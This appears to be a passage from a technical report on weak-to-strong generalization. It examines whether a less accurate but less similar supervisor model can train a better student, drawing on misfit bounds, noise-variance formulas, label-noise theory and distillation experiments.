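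Charikar and colleagues tested it by training only a linear last layer on frozen features. When a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one on 100 tasks with synthetic data, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The gain also tracked the misfit closely when small networks supervised a larger one in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility.

The identity can fail badly when the student cannot represent the truth. The apprentice who ignores gardens disagrees with the agent about both the weather and gardens, so his misfit is 400 + 25 = 425, while the gain is only 375. If the agent were perfect, the misfit would be 25 and the gain −25. Charikar and colleagues saw this failure when they swapped the two networks so that the student had the worse features. Misfit then matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. The same reversal happened without a swap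 when they gave both networks too little data to learn features well, because the smaller network then learned better ones. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student dropped the supervisor's errors or that it dropped things the supervisor had right, and a developer cannot tell which from unlabelled data alone.

Even where the identity holds exactly, misfit alone does not identify the best supervisor. The misfits for A, B and C are 0.5, 3.5 and 9, so choosing the largest would select C. Charikar and colleagues raised the question of how to obtain supervisors with large misfits, but a large misfit helps only if the student doesn't also inherit more error. To compare supervisors, a developer would have to subtract each one's misfit from its error, and estimating that error requires some true labels.

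### From squared error to classification

Most language-model experiments train on yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers and use cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes the student according to how little probability it gives to the label. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the misfit inequality to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. These behave enough like squared distance for a version of Pythagoras' theorem to hold. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on the student. For a yes-or-no question, the KL divergence from probability p to probability q is

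D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence depends on the order of p and q. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.64 with the supervisor's probability first and 1.61 with the student's first. Developers usually train these models by minimizing the version with the supervisor first, but the proof requires the version with the student first, so it does not cover the usual training.

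The inequality also requires a convex set of classifiers, which standard classifiers generally don't form. A standard classifier turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and a mixture of two such classifiers is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore trained a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's features. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

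Mulgund and Pabbaraju tried this with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones on four language datasets, using 100 classifiers. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss on all four datasets. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. They attributed much of this to the floor, since students had a substantial loss even when trained on true labels. When they measured both losses against the predictions of the best such student instead of the truth, gain and misfit matched much better. That supports their explanation, but the new measure leaves out the floor, so it isn't the quantity a developer cares about. The theorem also concerns loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers.

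Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the requirements that the student's functions form a convex set and include the truth. They averaged over the randomness in training both models and obtained

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + remainder

The remainder grows with the student's own error and with the distance between the student's predictions and those of an average supervisor. The average supervisor's predictions are the mean over all the supervisors that could have led to this particular student if the whole procedure were repeated many times with different training data. If the student matches that average, the remainder is zero and the student improves by at least the misfit. In one linear example, Xu and colleagues proved that making the student larger shrinks the remainder to zero while the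 misfit stays positive.

They also concluded that more confident students should improve more under cross-entropy, which fits the success of the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to the loss. In their experiments, combining ordinary and reversed cross-entropy consistently improved the students.

This is the least restrictive of the misfit results, but it is hard to use to choose between supervisors. The remainder contains the student's true error, which is what the developer wants to know. The result also describes an average over many possible supervisors, while a developer has a few that are already trained. Like the other two results, it concerns the student's gain over the supervisor, which was highest for C.

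### What the supervisors' own errors leave open

A developer who knows that a supervisor's error is 4 cannot tell from that how much of it the student will inherit. Li and Cai proved that even the exact sizes and overlaps of all the supervisors' errors leave a wide range open. The error of a student trained on any given mixture of the labels can take any value from the floor to the floor plus the whole error of the mixture, provided that there are enough independent patterns both inside and outside what the student can represent. If the floor is above zero but below the error of the mixture, a developer with all this information cannot even tell whether the student will beat the labels it trained on.

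In their smallest example, the student's error has a floor of 2 and the supervisors' average squared error is 5, with 4 units in one direction and 1 in another. If the student can represent only the direction with 1 unit, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its supervisors' error. If it can represent only the direction with 4 units, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. The size and spread of the supervisors' errors are the same in both cases.

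This can make a standard way of combining supervisors work poorly. Forecasters often weight sources to make the combined prediction as accurate as possible. When the sources' errors are unrelated, this means weighting each source in inverse proportion to its squared error. Suppose one supervisor has an inherited error of 0.1 and a filtered error of 10, and another has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 0.1. The standard weights are about 10% and 90%, and the student inherits an error of 0.81. Putting 91% of the weight on the first, less accurate supervisor would reduce the inherited error to 0.09. Li and Cai used this construction to prove that weighting by accuracy can be worse than the best weighting by an arbitrarily large factor, counting only the error above the floor.

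Differences between supervisors can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, two supervisors share a mistake that the student can represent, and make opposite mistakes that it cannot represent. Averaging their labels cancels the opposite mistakes and halves the error of the labels, but the student would have dropped those mistakes anyway, so it ends up exactly as good as with either supervisor alone.

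This shows that accuracy can fail as a guide, but not how often it does. Li and Cai simulated 2,000 sets of ten artificial supervisors whose squared errors ranged from 0.5 to 2. The student could represent 15 of 60 possible directions. When the errors were spread evenly over all directions, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. When the errors had more structure, so that the student often inherited nearly all or nearly none of a supervisor's error, the correlation fell to 0.34.

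The drop is expected. When errors are evenly spread, the student inherits about a quarter of any supervisor's error, so a less accurate supervisor usually passes on more. In the structured case, the inherited share varies enormously and is unrelated to accuracy. The exact values also depend on the chosen range of supervisor errors, and a wider range would have made accuracy a better guide in both cases. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave like this.

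In Goel and colleagues' language-model results, on questions that only the ceiling model got right, the share of wrong answers that a given student copied differed by only about three to six percentage points between the four supervisors. If that share is a reasonable proxy for the inherited share, those supervisors were closer to the evenly spread case than to the structured one, and accuracy would have been a decent guide to choosing among them. But the figures are averages over 15 tasks, which may hide large differences on a single task, and they count wrong answers instead of squared error.

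### Students that do not project

If a student can represent everything its supervisor can, and trains until it fits the labels as well as possible, it copies the supervisor exactly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the misfit is then zero, and so is the guaranteed gain. The guarantee therefore does not seem to explain why large language models beat their small supervisors, since a large model can presumably represent almost anything a small one can.

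A student may avoid some of its supervisor's errors partly because training stops before it has learned everything in the labels. Wu and colleagues studied linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. Such a student learns some directions in its feature space much faster than others. It inherits the supervisor's error in full in the directions it has learned and strongly dampens it in the rest. A student can therefore beat its supervisor, even if both could represent the whole task, when the truth lies in a few directions and most of the supervisor's error lies elsewhere. In their simulations, students did best at an intermediate stage of training. Which errors a student inherits thus depends on how long it trains as well as on its features, and an error it filters out early in training may be inherited later.

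The simple formula also fails when the student stops training early. A student that stops early, or whose training penalizes large weights, tends to make predictions that are too small even when its labels are perfect. A supervisor's errors can cancel some of this. In an example from Li and Cai, the student always predicts half of what the labels would teach it. If the truth is 1, it predicts 0.5 from perfect labels, but it correctly predicts 1 if the supervisor wrongly labels the answer 2. For such students, the formula needs an extra term for how the inherited error lines up with the student's own shortfall. Li and Cai proved that this term disappears for every possible truth and error only for an orthogonal projection, and that ignoring it can turn a predicted gain into a loss.

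With the extra term, their results cover any linear learner that treats all supervisors' labels the same way. They do not cover cases where a developer retunes the training settings for each supervisor, or ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the features. Squared error also differs from accuracy. If an inherited error lowers a student's probability for a correct "yes" from 90% to 60%, its squared error rises but its answer is still right. The threefold advantage of B's student over A's therefore does not predict how language models would compare.

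## When low overlap outweighs low accuracy

A student can do well under an inaccurate supervisor if it inherits little of the supervisor's error. To use this, a developer has to know how much accuracy is worth giving up for errors that the student will mostly filter out. Dong, Li and colleagues worked this out in *Discrepancies are Virtue* for one kind of error, which arises when a supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy labels.

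### Noise that the supervisor learned

Suppose a supervisor learns a task from 500 slightly noisy labels that are right on average. It fits some of the noise, so it would have made different mistakes if trained on another 500 labels. This part of its error is the variance. The rest is the bias, which comes mainly from features that cannot express the task and would remain with new labels.

Dong and colleagues assume that variance is by far the larger part. They also assume that both models are linear and train until they fit their labels as closely as they can. The outcome then depends on six quantities:

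- d_w and d_s are the feature dimensions of the supervisor and the student, meaning how many independent features each one effectively uses.
- d_o is their feature overlap. It is 0 if the two sets of features are unrelated, and it equals the smaller of d_w and d_s if one set contains the other. Partly related features count in part.
- n is the number of true labels the supervisor trains on.
- N is the number of examples the supervisor labels for the student.
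- s² is the variance of the noise in the n true labels.

If the features follow a normal distribution, the average squared errors due to noise are

supervisor's variance = s² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student's variance = s² × [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The supervisor's variance grows with d_w because every extra feature is another way to fit noise. It shrinks as n grows because the noise averages out over more labels.

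The supervisor's learned noise is spread evenly over its d_w features, and the student's formula splits it into two parts. The student can represent the d_o shared features, so it copies all the noise there. More supervisor labels don't help with this part, because they repeat the same mistakes. The student cannot represent the other d_w − d_o features, so the noise there acts like random label errors. A student with d_s adjustable weights still fits a fraction d_s/N of these errors by accident, and this fraction shrinks as N grows. The two parts correspond to inherited and filtered error, except that with a finite number of labels a little of the filtered error remains.

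Dong and colleagues illustrate this with cars. Suppose the student recognizes a car's make by its logo and the supervisor by the car's design. Noise in the supervisor's training labels causes it to associate some designs with the wrong make. These errors have little to do with logos, so most of the labels the student sees for each logo are right, and with enough examples it learns the logos correctly.

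### A worked trade

Let n = 500, N = 5,000 and d_s = 100, and suppose both supervisors can express the task perfectly. Supervisor A has 100 features and shares most of them with the student, while supervisor B has 200 and shares few.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Features (d_w) | 100 | 200 |
| Overlap with the student (d_o) | 80 | 10 |
| Supervisor's error | **0.251 s²** | 0.669 s² |
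| Student's error | 0.202 s² | **0.046 s²** |

For B's student, the sum is 10 + (100/5,000) × 190 = 13.8. Dividing this by 500 − 200 − 1 = 299 gives 0.046. B's error is 2.7 times A's, but the error of B's student is less than a quarter of that of A's student. This comparison uses final error, so it does not depend on how PGR treats bad supervisors.

Training the student directly on the 500 true labels would give it an error of 0.251 s². Supervising it with A reduces that error only slightly, while supervising it with B reduces it by more than 80%.

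Under the formula, a more accurate supervisor still produces a better student when the overlap stays the same. If B had 1,000 true labels instead of 500, its own error would fall to 0.250 s² and its student's to 0.017 s². B is the better choice despite its lower accuracy because the student doesn't copy its extra error.

### Where B's lead ends

The numbers in the example favour B, and changing any of several of them reverses the result.

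With everything else fixed, B produces the better student if its overlap is at most about 57. When supervisor labels are plentiful, the supervisor with the lower d_o / (n − d_w − 1) produces the better student.

With fewer than about N = 350 supervisor labels, B's student does worse than A's, because B has much more noise and the student needs more examples to filter it out. At N = 200, the students' errors are 0.23 s² with A and 0.35 s² with B.

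**True labels.** Below about n = 222, B's student is also worse, because a supervisor with 200 features and barely more labels than features learns mostly noise.

**Bias.** If B's features cannot fully express the task, part of the truth is missing from its labels. Write ρ_w for the error that the supervisor's best possible weights would leave, and ρ_s for the same quantity for the student. Dong and colleagues proved that

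student's bias ≤ ρ_w × [1 + d_w / (n − d_w − 1)] + ρ_s

For B, the factor in square brackets is 1.67. B's student leads by 0.155 s². If the bias reaches this upper limit and A has no such gap, a ρ_w of about 0.09 s² cancels that lead, which is less than a tenth of the noise variance in a single label.

The bias condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Because the truth and both sets of features in this model are built from the same underlying variables, both models can express the task perfectly only if it lies entirely within the features they share. B could teach the student nothing if they had no fully shared directions. They have at most ten, and these must contain the whole task.

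B's student therefore learns the task through the shared features. B's other features, which the student cannot represent, help only because most of B's noise ends up in them. This argument for dissimilar supervisors differs from Goel and colleagues' argument about complementary knowledge, and evidence for one does not support the other.

More supervisor labels always help in this formula, but they can hurt in other settings. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear students that use exactly the same features as their supervisor and have fewer labels than features. Such a student beats its supervisor only if the number of labels is within a certain range. The student learns too little of the task below that range and reproduces the supervisor's noise above it. In a second model, where the student had more features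 than the supervisor, more labels could still hurt when there were fewer labels than student features. Adding labels helped when there were more labels than student features, as in the worked example. They also cite a large study of language models in which too many supervisor labels removed the gain.

### The synthetic experiment

Dong and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data. The student had 100 features and every supervisor had 200, with overlaps of 10, 50 or 90. The supervisors all had the same numbers of features and labels, so the noise in their predictions was the same on average. The experiment varied overlap at nearly equal accuracy, so it did not test a trade-off between the two.

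The measured errors followed the formulas closely. Lower overlap gave a higher PGR and a higher outperforming ratio, which compares the student with direct training on the true labels. With an overlap of 10, the student beat both its supervisor and direct training when n was moderate and N was large enough, but direct training did better again as n kept growing. With an overlap of 90, the student still beat its supervisor but not direct training. When the noise was so low that bias mattered as much as variance, the student could fail to beat even its supervisor.

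The set-up makes low overlap look better than it would on a task worth learning. The target was a random combination of 300 variables, with the early ones weighted most heavily. The student's features covered variables 1 to 100. The supervisor with an overlap of 10 covered variables 91 to 290, so the two shared only variables 91 to 100. On average, these account for less than 2% of the target's variance, compared with about 11% for the variables shared at an overlap of 50 and 36% at an overlap of 90. The student with the best scores, at an overlap of 10, could therefore learn almost nothing of the task from its supervisor.

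The student of the supervisor with an overlap of 10 scored well because there was so little to learn. The target's variance was only about 0.0003, while the noise in each label had a variance of 0.01. A model that always answered zero would have had an error of about 0.0003. The formula gives a supervisor with 200 features and 500 labels an error of about 0.0067, more than twenty times as much. The experiment confirms that students filter out noise outside the shared features. But on a task with a stronger signal, the supervisor with an overlap of 10 would have been a very bad choice, because its student would have missed nearly all of that signal.

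### Guessing ages from photographs

The main test on real data used UTKFace, 23,708 photographs of faces labelled with ages from 0 to 116. The student was a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. The five supervisors came from the ResNet family of image-recognition networks. Dong and colleagues froze every model's features and trained only a linear last layer, which kept the set-up close to the theory. They defined a model's dimension as the number of directions that hold 99% of the variation in its features. CLIP's dimension was 443.

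| Supervisor | Width of its features | d_w | d_o | d_o / d_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 168 | 0.86 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130 | 0.87 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301 | 0.58 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 355 | 0.58 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 340 | 0.58 |

PGR and the outperforming ratio tended to be higher when d_o/d_w was lower, as the theory predicts. But the overlaps in the table probably don't measure what the features have in common. CLIP represents each picture with 768 numbers and the ResNets use 512 or 2,048, so their features cannot be compared directly. Dong and colleagues matched them up with a random rotation, which scrambles any real relation between the two sets.

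Each overlap in the table is within 1% of d_s × d_w divided by the smaller of the two widths (for ResNet50, 443 × 522 / 768 = 301). Features unrelated to faces would have given the same values if they had the same dimensions. This is why d_o/d_w takes only two values, one for the narrow ResNets and one for the wide ones. The experiment shows that the wide ResNets were better supervisors by these scores, but not that low overlap was the reason.

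One could measure real overlap by comparing how both models' features vary over the same pictures. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proposed a metric of this kind that needs no labels.

Two further experiments have similar problems. In one, models sorted coloured handwritten digits into low and high, and the overlaps were again within about 8% of what a random rotation would give. In the other, four small BERT language models supervised a larger one, Electra, on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences marked positive or negative. BERT-Medium had the lowest overlap for its size, but it was also the largest of the four supervisors and probably the most accurate, so its good results are equally consistent with choosing supervisors by accuracy.

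Dong and colleagues also added noise to the training labels and found that PGR and the outperforming ratio rose. This fits the idea that students filter out noise. But both scores compare the student with models that the noise also makes worse, so the scores can rise even when the student gets worse.

None of these experiments clearly shows a less accurate supervisor producing a more accurate student. The results do cover students' final error as well as PGR. For a fixed student, n and N, direct training gives the same error whichever supervisor is tested, so a higher outperforming ratio means a lower final error. On UTKFace, the students of ResNet50 and ResNet152 also tended to have a lower squared error than ResNet18's student. However, the discussion of these results doesn't compare the supervisors' own accuracy. The wide ResNets have more features and so more variance, but deeper ResNets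 also tend to have better features, and either effect could have been larger.

### The case for accuracy

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came to a conclusion that seems to favour Supervisor A. They considered classification, measured errors with KL divergence, and proved that

supervisor's error − C√misfit ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√misfit

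where C is a constant and the misfit is again the student's disagreement with its supervisor. Lowering the supervisor's error lowers both limits, and Yao and colleagues concluded that a stronger supervisor can improve the student.

That follows if the misfit stays the same, but changing the supervisor usually changes the misfit. For squared error, the triangle inequality gives a similar pair of limits, because the square roots of the student's and supervisor's errors differ by at most the square root of the misfit. In the worked trade, the misfit is 0.049 s² with A and 0.623 s² with B. The limits for the student's error are 0.08 s² and 0.52 s² with A, and 0.001 s² and 2.6 s² with B. The actual errors, 0.202 s² with A and 0.046 s² with B, lie within these limits, so the lower error with B is consistent with this kind of bound.

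The lower limit also counts against a supervisor that is too similar to its student, because a student that ends up agreeing with its supervisor almost everywhere cannot be much better than it. Yao and colleagues noticed that training is designed to minimize the disagreement a student needs to improve on its supervisor.

Yao and colleagues assume almost nothing about the supervisor's errors, so their limits must cover the case where the student copies the worst of B's errors. Dong and colleagues assume that the errors are noise spread evenly over the supervisor's features, that the shared features can express the task, and that the student has enough labels to filter out the rest of the noise. A developer who has no reason to believe these things about B should prefer A, because A's student has a better worst case and nothing else known favours B.

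Yao and colleagues also ran experiments that held the student and the task fixed. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is less harmful. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In both families, a given student was more accurate when its supervisor was larger. This is good evidence for choosing the more accurate supervisor when the candidates differ mainly in size. It doesn't show what happens when the less accurate supervisor is also less similar to the student, because every supervisor came from the student's own family and the researchers didn't measure overlap.

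When the students trained for longer, they imitated their supervisors more closely and their accuracy fell. The largest GPT-2 became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2, which scored 91%. The supervisor's accuracy therefore matters more with longer training, because the student filters out fewer of the supervisor's errors.

The students also inherited their supervisors' calibration, which measures whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. Yao and colleagues proved limits for calibration similar to those for accuracy. As the supervisors got larger, the students' calibration first improved and then got worse, so the best supervisor for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

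Other theoretical work explains when accuracy is a safe guide. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with random features, where a network's strength depends only on how many features it has. For a certain class of simple targets, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to a quarter. For other targets, or if training stops at another time, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. Because the supervisors differ only in their number of features, a developer in this setting cannot choose a less accurate supervisor that uses a different kind of feature.

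An accuracy gap can also be harmless without any difference in features. A supervisor with too little regularization (too weak a penalty on large weights) overfits its labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student with suitable regularization can undo some of the damage.

### Real models with the same student

No published comparison of real models seems to show that a less accurate but more dissimilar supervisor produces the better student on the same task. The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another that is usually larger and more capable. Less accurate supervisors sometimes produce better students in distillation, but for reasons that don't strengthen the case for Supervisor B.

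Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters under 24 supervisors, which differed in size and in how much text they had learned from. The student usually gained more from more capable supervisors, and the weakest ones made it worse. But among the three larger sizes of supervisor trained on the most text, the order was reversed on a set of 15 question-answering and reasoning tests. (The smallest size, with 0.7 billion parameters, was the least accurate and helped the student least.)

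| Supervisor's size | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 43.2% | **4.3%** |
| 3.8 billion | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | **46.6%** | 2.8% |

The least accurate of these three supervisors produced the student with the best final performance. However, that supervisor had the same architecture and size as the student, so it was presumably also the most similar to it. The students learned from the true text as well as the supervisor's predictions, and the true text may have corrected some of the supervisor's errors. The result also depends on the test. When Lu and Liu measured how well the student predicted text like its training data, the supervisors with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters both produced better students than the one with 1.7 billion.

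Similarity also seemed to help in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), where students learned from reasoning that other models had written out. Supervisors with 235 and 671 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. Supervisors from distant model families often gave worse results too, perhaps because unfamiliar ways of reasoning are harder to learn. Written reasoning contains much more than a yes-or-no label, so similarity may matter less when the student sees only answers.

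*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a student with 4 billion parameters and three larger supervisors, all from the Qwen3 family. The largest supervisor, with 32 billion parameters, produced the worst student in all three training settings. The 14-billion supervisor did better than the 8-billion one in two settings and worse in the third. In one setting, the 14-billion supervisor led to higher final accuracy (34.5% against 33.7%) even though the student closed less of its gap to that supervisor (67% against 70%), so choosing by a ratio like PGR would have meant picking the wrong supervisor. Each combination had only one training run, and differences of under a point could easily be chance.

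The clearest result in favour of accuracy comes from speech recognition. *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (2026) compared six supervisor-student pairs and found that the supervisor's word error rate was the best predictor of the student's. In one comparison, one supervisor was 25% worse than another, and nearly the whole gap carried over to their students, whose error rates were 14.7% and 11.9%. These students learned to reproduce their supervisor's internal representations almost perfectly, which left them little chance to filter out its errors.

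## How random noise passes for useful difference

A supervisor can differ from its student because it has different knowledge or because some of its answers are random errors. These errors lower both its accuracy and its measured similarity to the student, so a supervisor with noisy labels looks much like Supervisor B, which is less accurate but different from the student.

### Two supervisors with the same scores

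Suppose the student gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a supervisor gets the same 75 right plus another 10. The supervisor is 85% accurate, and its error consistency with the student, k, is 0.69. Flipping 20% of the supervisor's labels at random makes, on average, 15 of the 75 answers that both had right wrong. Among the student's 25 mistakes, 2 of the supervisor's 10 right answers become wrong and 3 of its 15 wrong answers become right. The supervisor's accuracy falls to 71% and k falls to 0.34.

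A second supervisor is good at chemistry and not much else. It answers all 20 chemistry questions correctly, including 11 that the student misses. Outside chemistry, it makes all 14 of the student's mistakes and 15 others.

| | Before the flips | After the flips | Chemistry supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the supervisor right | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Only the student right | 0 | 15 | 15 |
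| Both wrong | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 85% | 71% | 71% |
| Error consistency (k) | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The last two columns are identical, so no combination of accuracy and error consistency can tell these supervisors apart. For each source of training labels, *SIMIT* (2026) compares the error rate where the student is right with the error rate where the student is wrong. That comparison can't tell these supervisors apart either, because both are wrong on 20% of the questions the student gets right and 56% of those it gets wrong.

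The two supervisors differ in what a student can learn from them. The three lucky corrections follow no pattern, so a student can't learn anything from them about new questions. A student that ignored the flips and learned all of the original supervisor's answers would reach 85%, as it would have without the flips. The noise made the supervisor look much less similar but added no knowledge. With the chemistry supervisor, a student that learned the chemistry and ignored the new errors would reach 86%. But if those 15 errors also follow a rule (say they are all about history), the student may learn them too and end at 71%.

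Noise moves k towards 0 whatever information the supervisor has. Flipping a share e of the labels multiplies the numerator of k by 1 − 2e and usually increases the denominator. A perfect copy of the student starts with a k of 1. Flipping 20% of its answers at random lowers k to 0.53 and makes the copy right on 5 of the 25 questions the student got wrong, even though it has no information that the student lacks.

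### What random flips cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out when a learner can recover from random errors. They imagined a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from past searches, some of which missed a hidden stash. In their model, each label is wrong with the same probability e, below one half, independently of the others. The learner picks, from a finite set of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. With enough examples, that rule will very probably be close to the true one.

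This works because random flips leave the ranking of the rules unchanged. A rule disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. If the rule is wrong on a share r of questions, it therefore disagrees with a share

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r

of the labels. A rule with a lower r always has a lower expected disagreement, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains.

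The noise does bring the rules' measured error rates closer together. Suppose one rule is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 20%. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the rules disagree with 26% and 32% of them. If 40% are flipped, they disagree with 42% and 44%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 and then to 2. Random variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed to tell the rules apart grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. Compared with labels that have no flips, that is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

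The full bound on the number of labels that suffices is

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2e)²]

where H is the number of rules, ε is the error the developer will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With a million rules and both ε and δ at 5%, this gives about 39,000 labels at a flip rate of 20% and 350,000 at 40%. A cleverer method could need fewer labels overall, but in the worst case it could not escape the factor for noise. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proved a lower bound with the same factor, which holds even for learners that use quantum computers.

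The guarantee assumes that the flips are independent of each other and of the question, and that the true rule is among those considered. It also assumes that the learner finds the rule with the fewest disagreements, which Angluin and Laird showed can be computationally intractable. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't search through rules this way, so the factor is only a rough guide there.

When the labels come from a supervisor, the "true rule" is what the supervisor would have answered without noise. More labels bring the student closer to that rule, but not closer to the truth where the supervisor is consistently wrong.

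### Errors that more labels do not remove

If the flip rate varies between questions but stays below one half for each, the true rule still disagrees with the fewest labels in the long run, though the ranking of imperfect rules may change. Diochnos considers this case because human experts find some examples harder to label than others. With more than two options, the correct label only has to be more common than any single wrong one. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks trained to recognize handwritten digits tolerated wrong labels concentrated on easily confused digits about as well as evenly spread ones, until the most common wrong label became nearly as frequent as the right one.

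Trained supervisors often break this condition. If a supervisor labels whales as fish, its error rate on questions about whales is close to 100%, however accurate it is overall. Another thousand whale questions would add about a thousand more wrong labels, and a student that can represent the mistake will learn it more firmly.

### Synthetic supervisors with chosen errors

Burns and colleagues tested this directly in an appendix to their work. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computed on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only some of these features. The student was a linear classifier that could use all of them, so it was able to reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of labels:

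- **The supervisor's own labels.** The student improved very little on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which means that it had copied many of the errors.
- **True labels with random flips**, enough to bring them down to the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A supervisor's labels with random flips on top.** The student came close to the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips.

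The third result is the noisy supervisor of the earlier example. The student removed most of the noise and got back the supervisor underneath.

In a further test, Burns and colleagues built six equally accurate sets of labels for each language dataset from their main experiments. One set came from an ordinary weak supervisor. They made each of the other five by starting from true labels and flipping the labels of random examples, the longest examples, the shortest examples, the examples on which a large model trained on true labels was least confident, or the examples which that model got right most confidently. The recovered share of the performance gap varied widely among the six. Since the sets had the same accuracy and the same ceiling, the students' final accuracy must have varied too.

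The last of the six sets shows that low overlap can be misleading. All its errors are on questions that the large model answers correctly and confidently, so the two share no mistakes. A developer looking for the least similar supervisor would choose it first, even though its errors are all on questions where the large model needed no help.

Training also went differently depending on the kind of error. With a weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes, much sooner on the longest examples. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar theoretical result for small image networks with plenty of data, where the student corrects wrong labels early on but can get worse if training continues.

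Finally, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding to every question a sentence that gave away the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the extra loss term that rewards confidence, it recovered about 5% instead of about 80%. The supervisor was as accurate as before. The only change was that all its errors had become easy to predict from the input.

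In these tests, random errors did less harm than learnable ones at the same accuracy. If two supervisors are both 71% accurate and one makes its errors because of random noise, that one has more underlying ability than its accuracy suggests, and its low similarity to the student is a fair sign of this. The noise itself doesn't help, because the same supervisor without it would be more accurate, look more similar to the student, and teach the student at least as much from fewer labels. Burns and colleagues also note that random noise is an easy case, and quite unlike the errors that people would make.

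### Random and structured errors in later experiments

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a language model of about 395 million parameters to sort messages, for example by choosing which department should handle a support ticket. A larger model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri replaced some labels with wrong ones, using either a random wrong option or the one that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one.

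| Wrong labels in training | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, confusable option | −7.4 points |

At the same error rate, confusable errors did more than twice as much harm as random ones. Each result comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri chose the confusable options partly from the test questions, which may exaggerate the difference.

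Their results also allow a rough check on the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule. By that rule, 2,818 labels with a flip rate of 20% should be as useful as about 1,010 clean ones. The model trained on those noisy labels scored about 83.5%, and one trained on 987 clean labels scored 82.7%. At a flip rate of 40%, the noisy labels should be only as useful as 113 clean ones, but the model trained on them scored about 78%, while one trained on 143 clean labels scored about 74%. This may be partly because most of these tasks have more than two options, so random errors spread out and are easier to outvote, and partly because the models with more labels trained for more steps.

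Structured errors can harm a student less than random ones do. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) used a medical image model called BiomedCLIP as the supervisor and compared its labels with true labels randomly corrupted at the same rate. Students were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one. On two benchmarks, PCAM and the skin-lesion images of ISIC 2019, students of the real supervisor scored about 0.08 to 0.20 lower than students trained on the randomly corrupted labels. On chest X-rays they scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher. One possible reason is that a real supervisor tends to mislabel borderline images, while random flips also corrupt the labels of clear ones. Which kind of error did more harm depended on the task, so a developer has to test for it.

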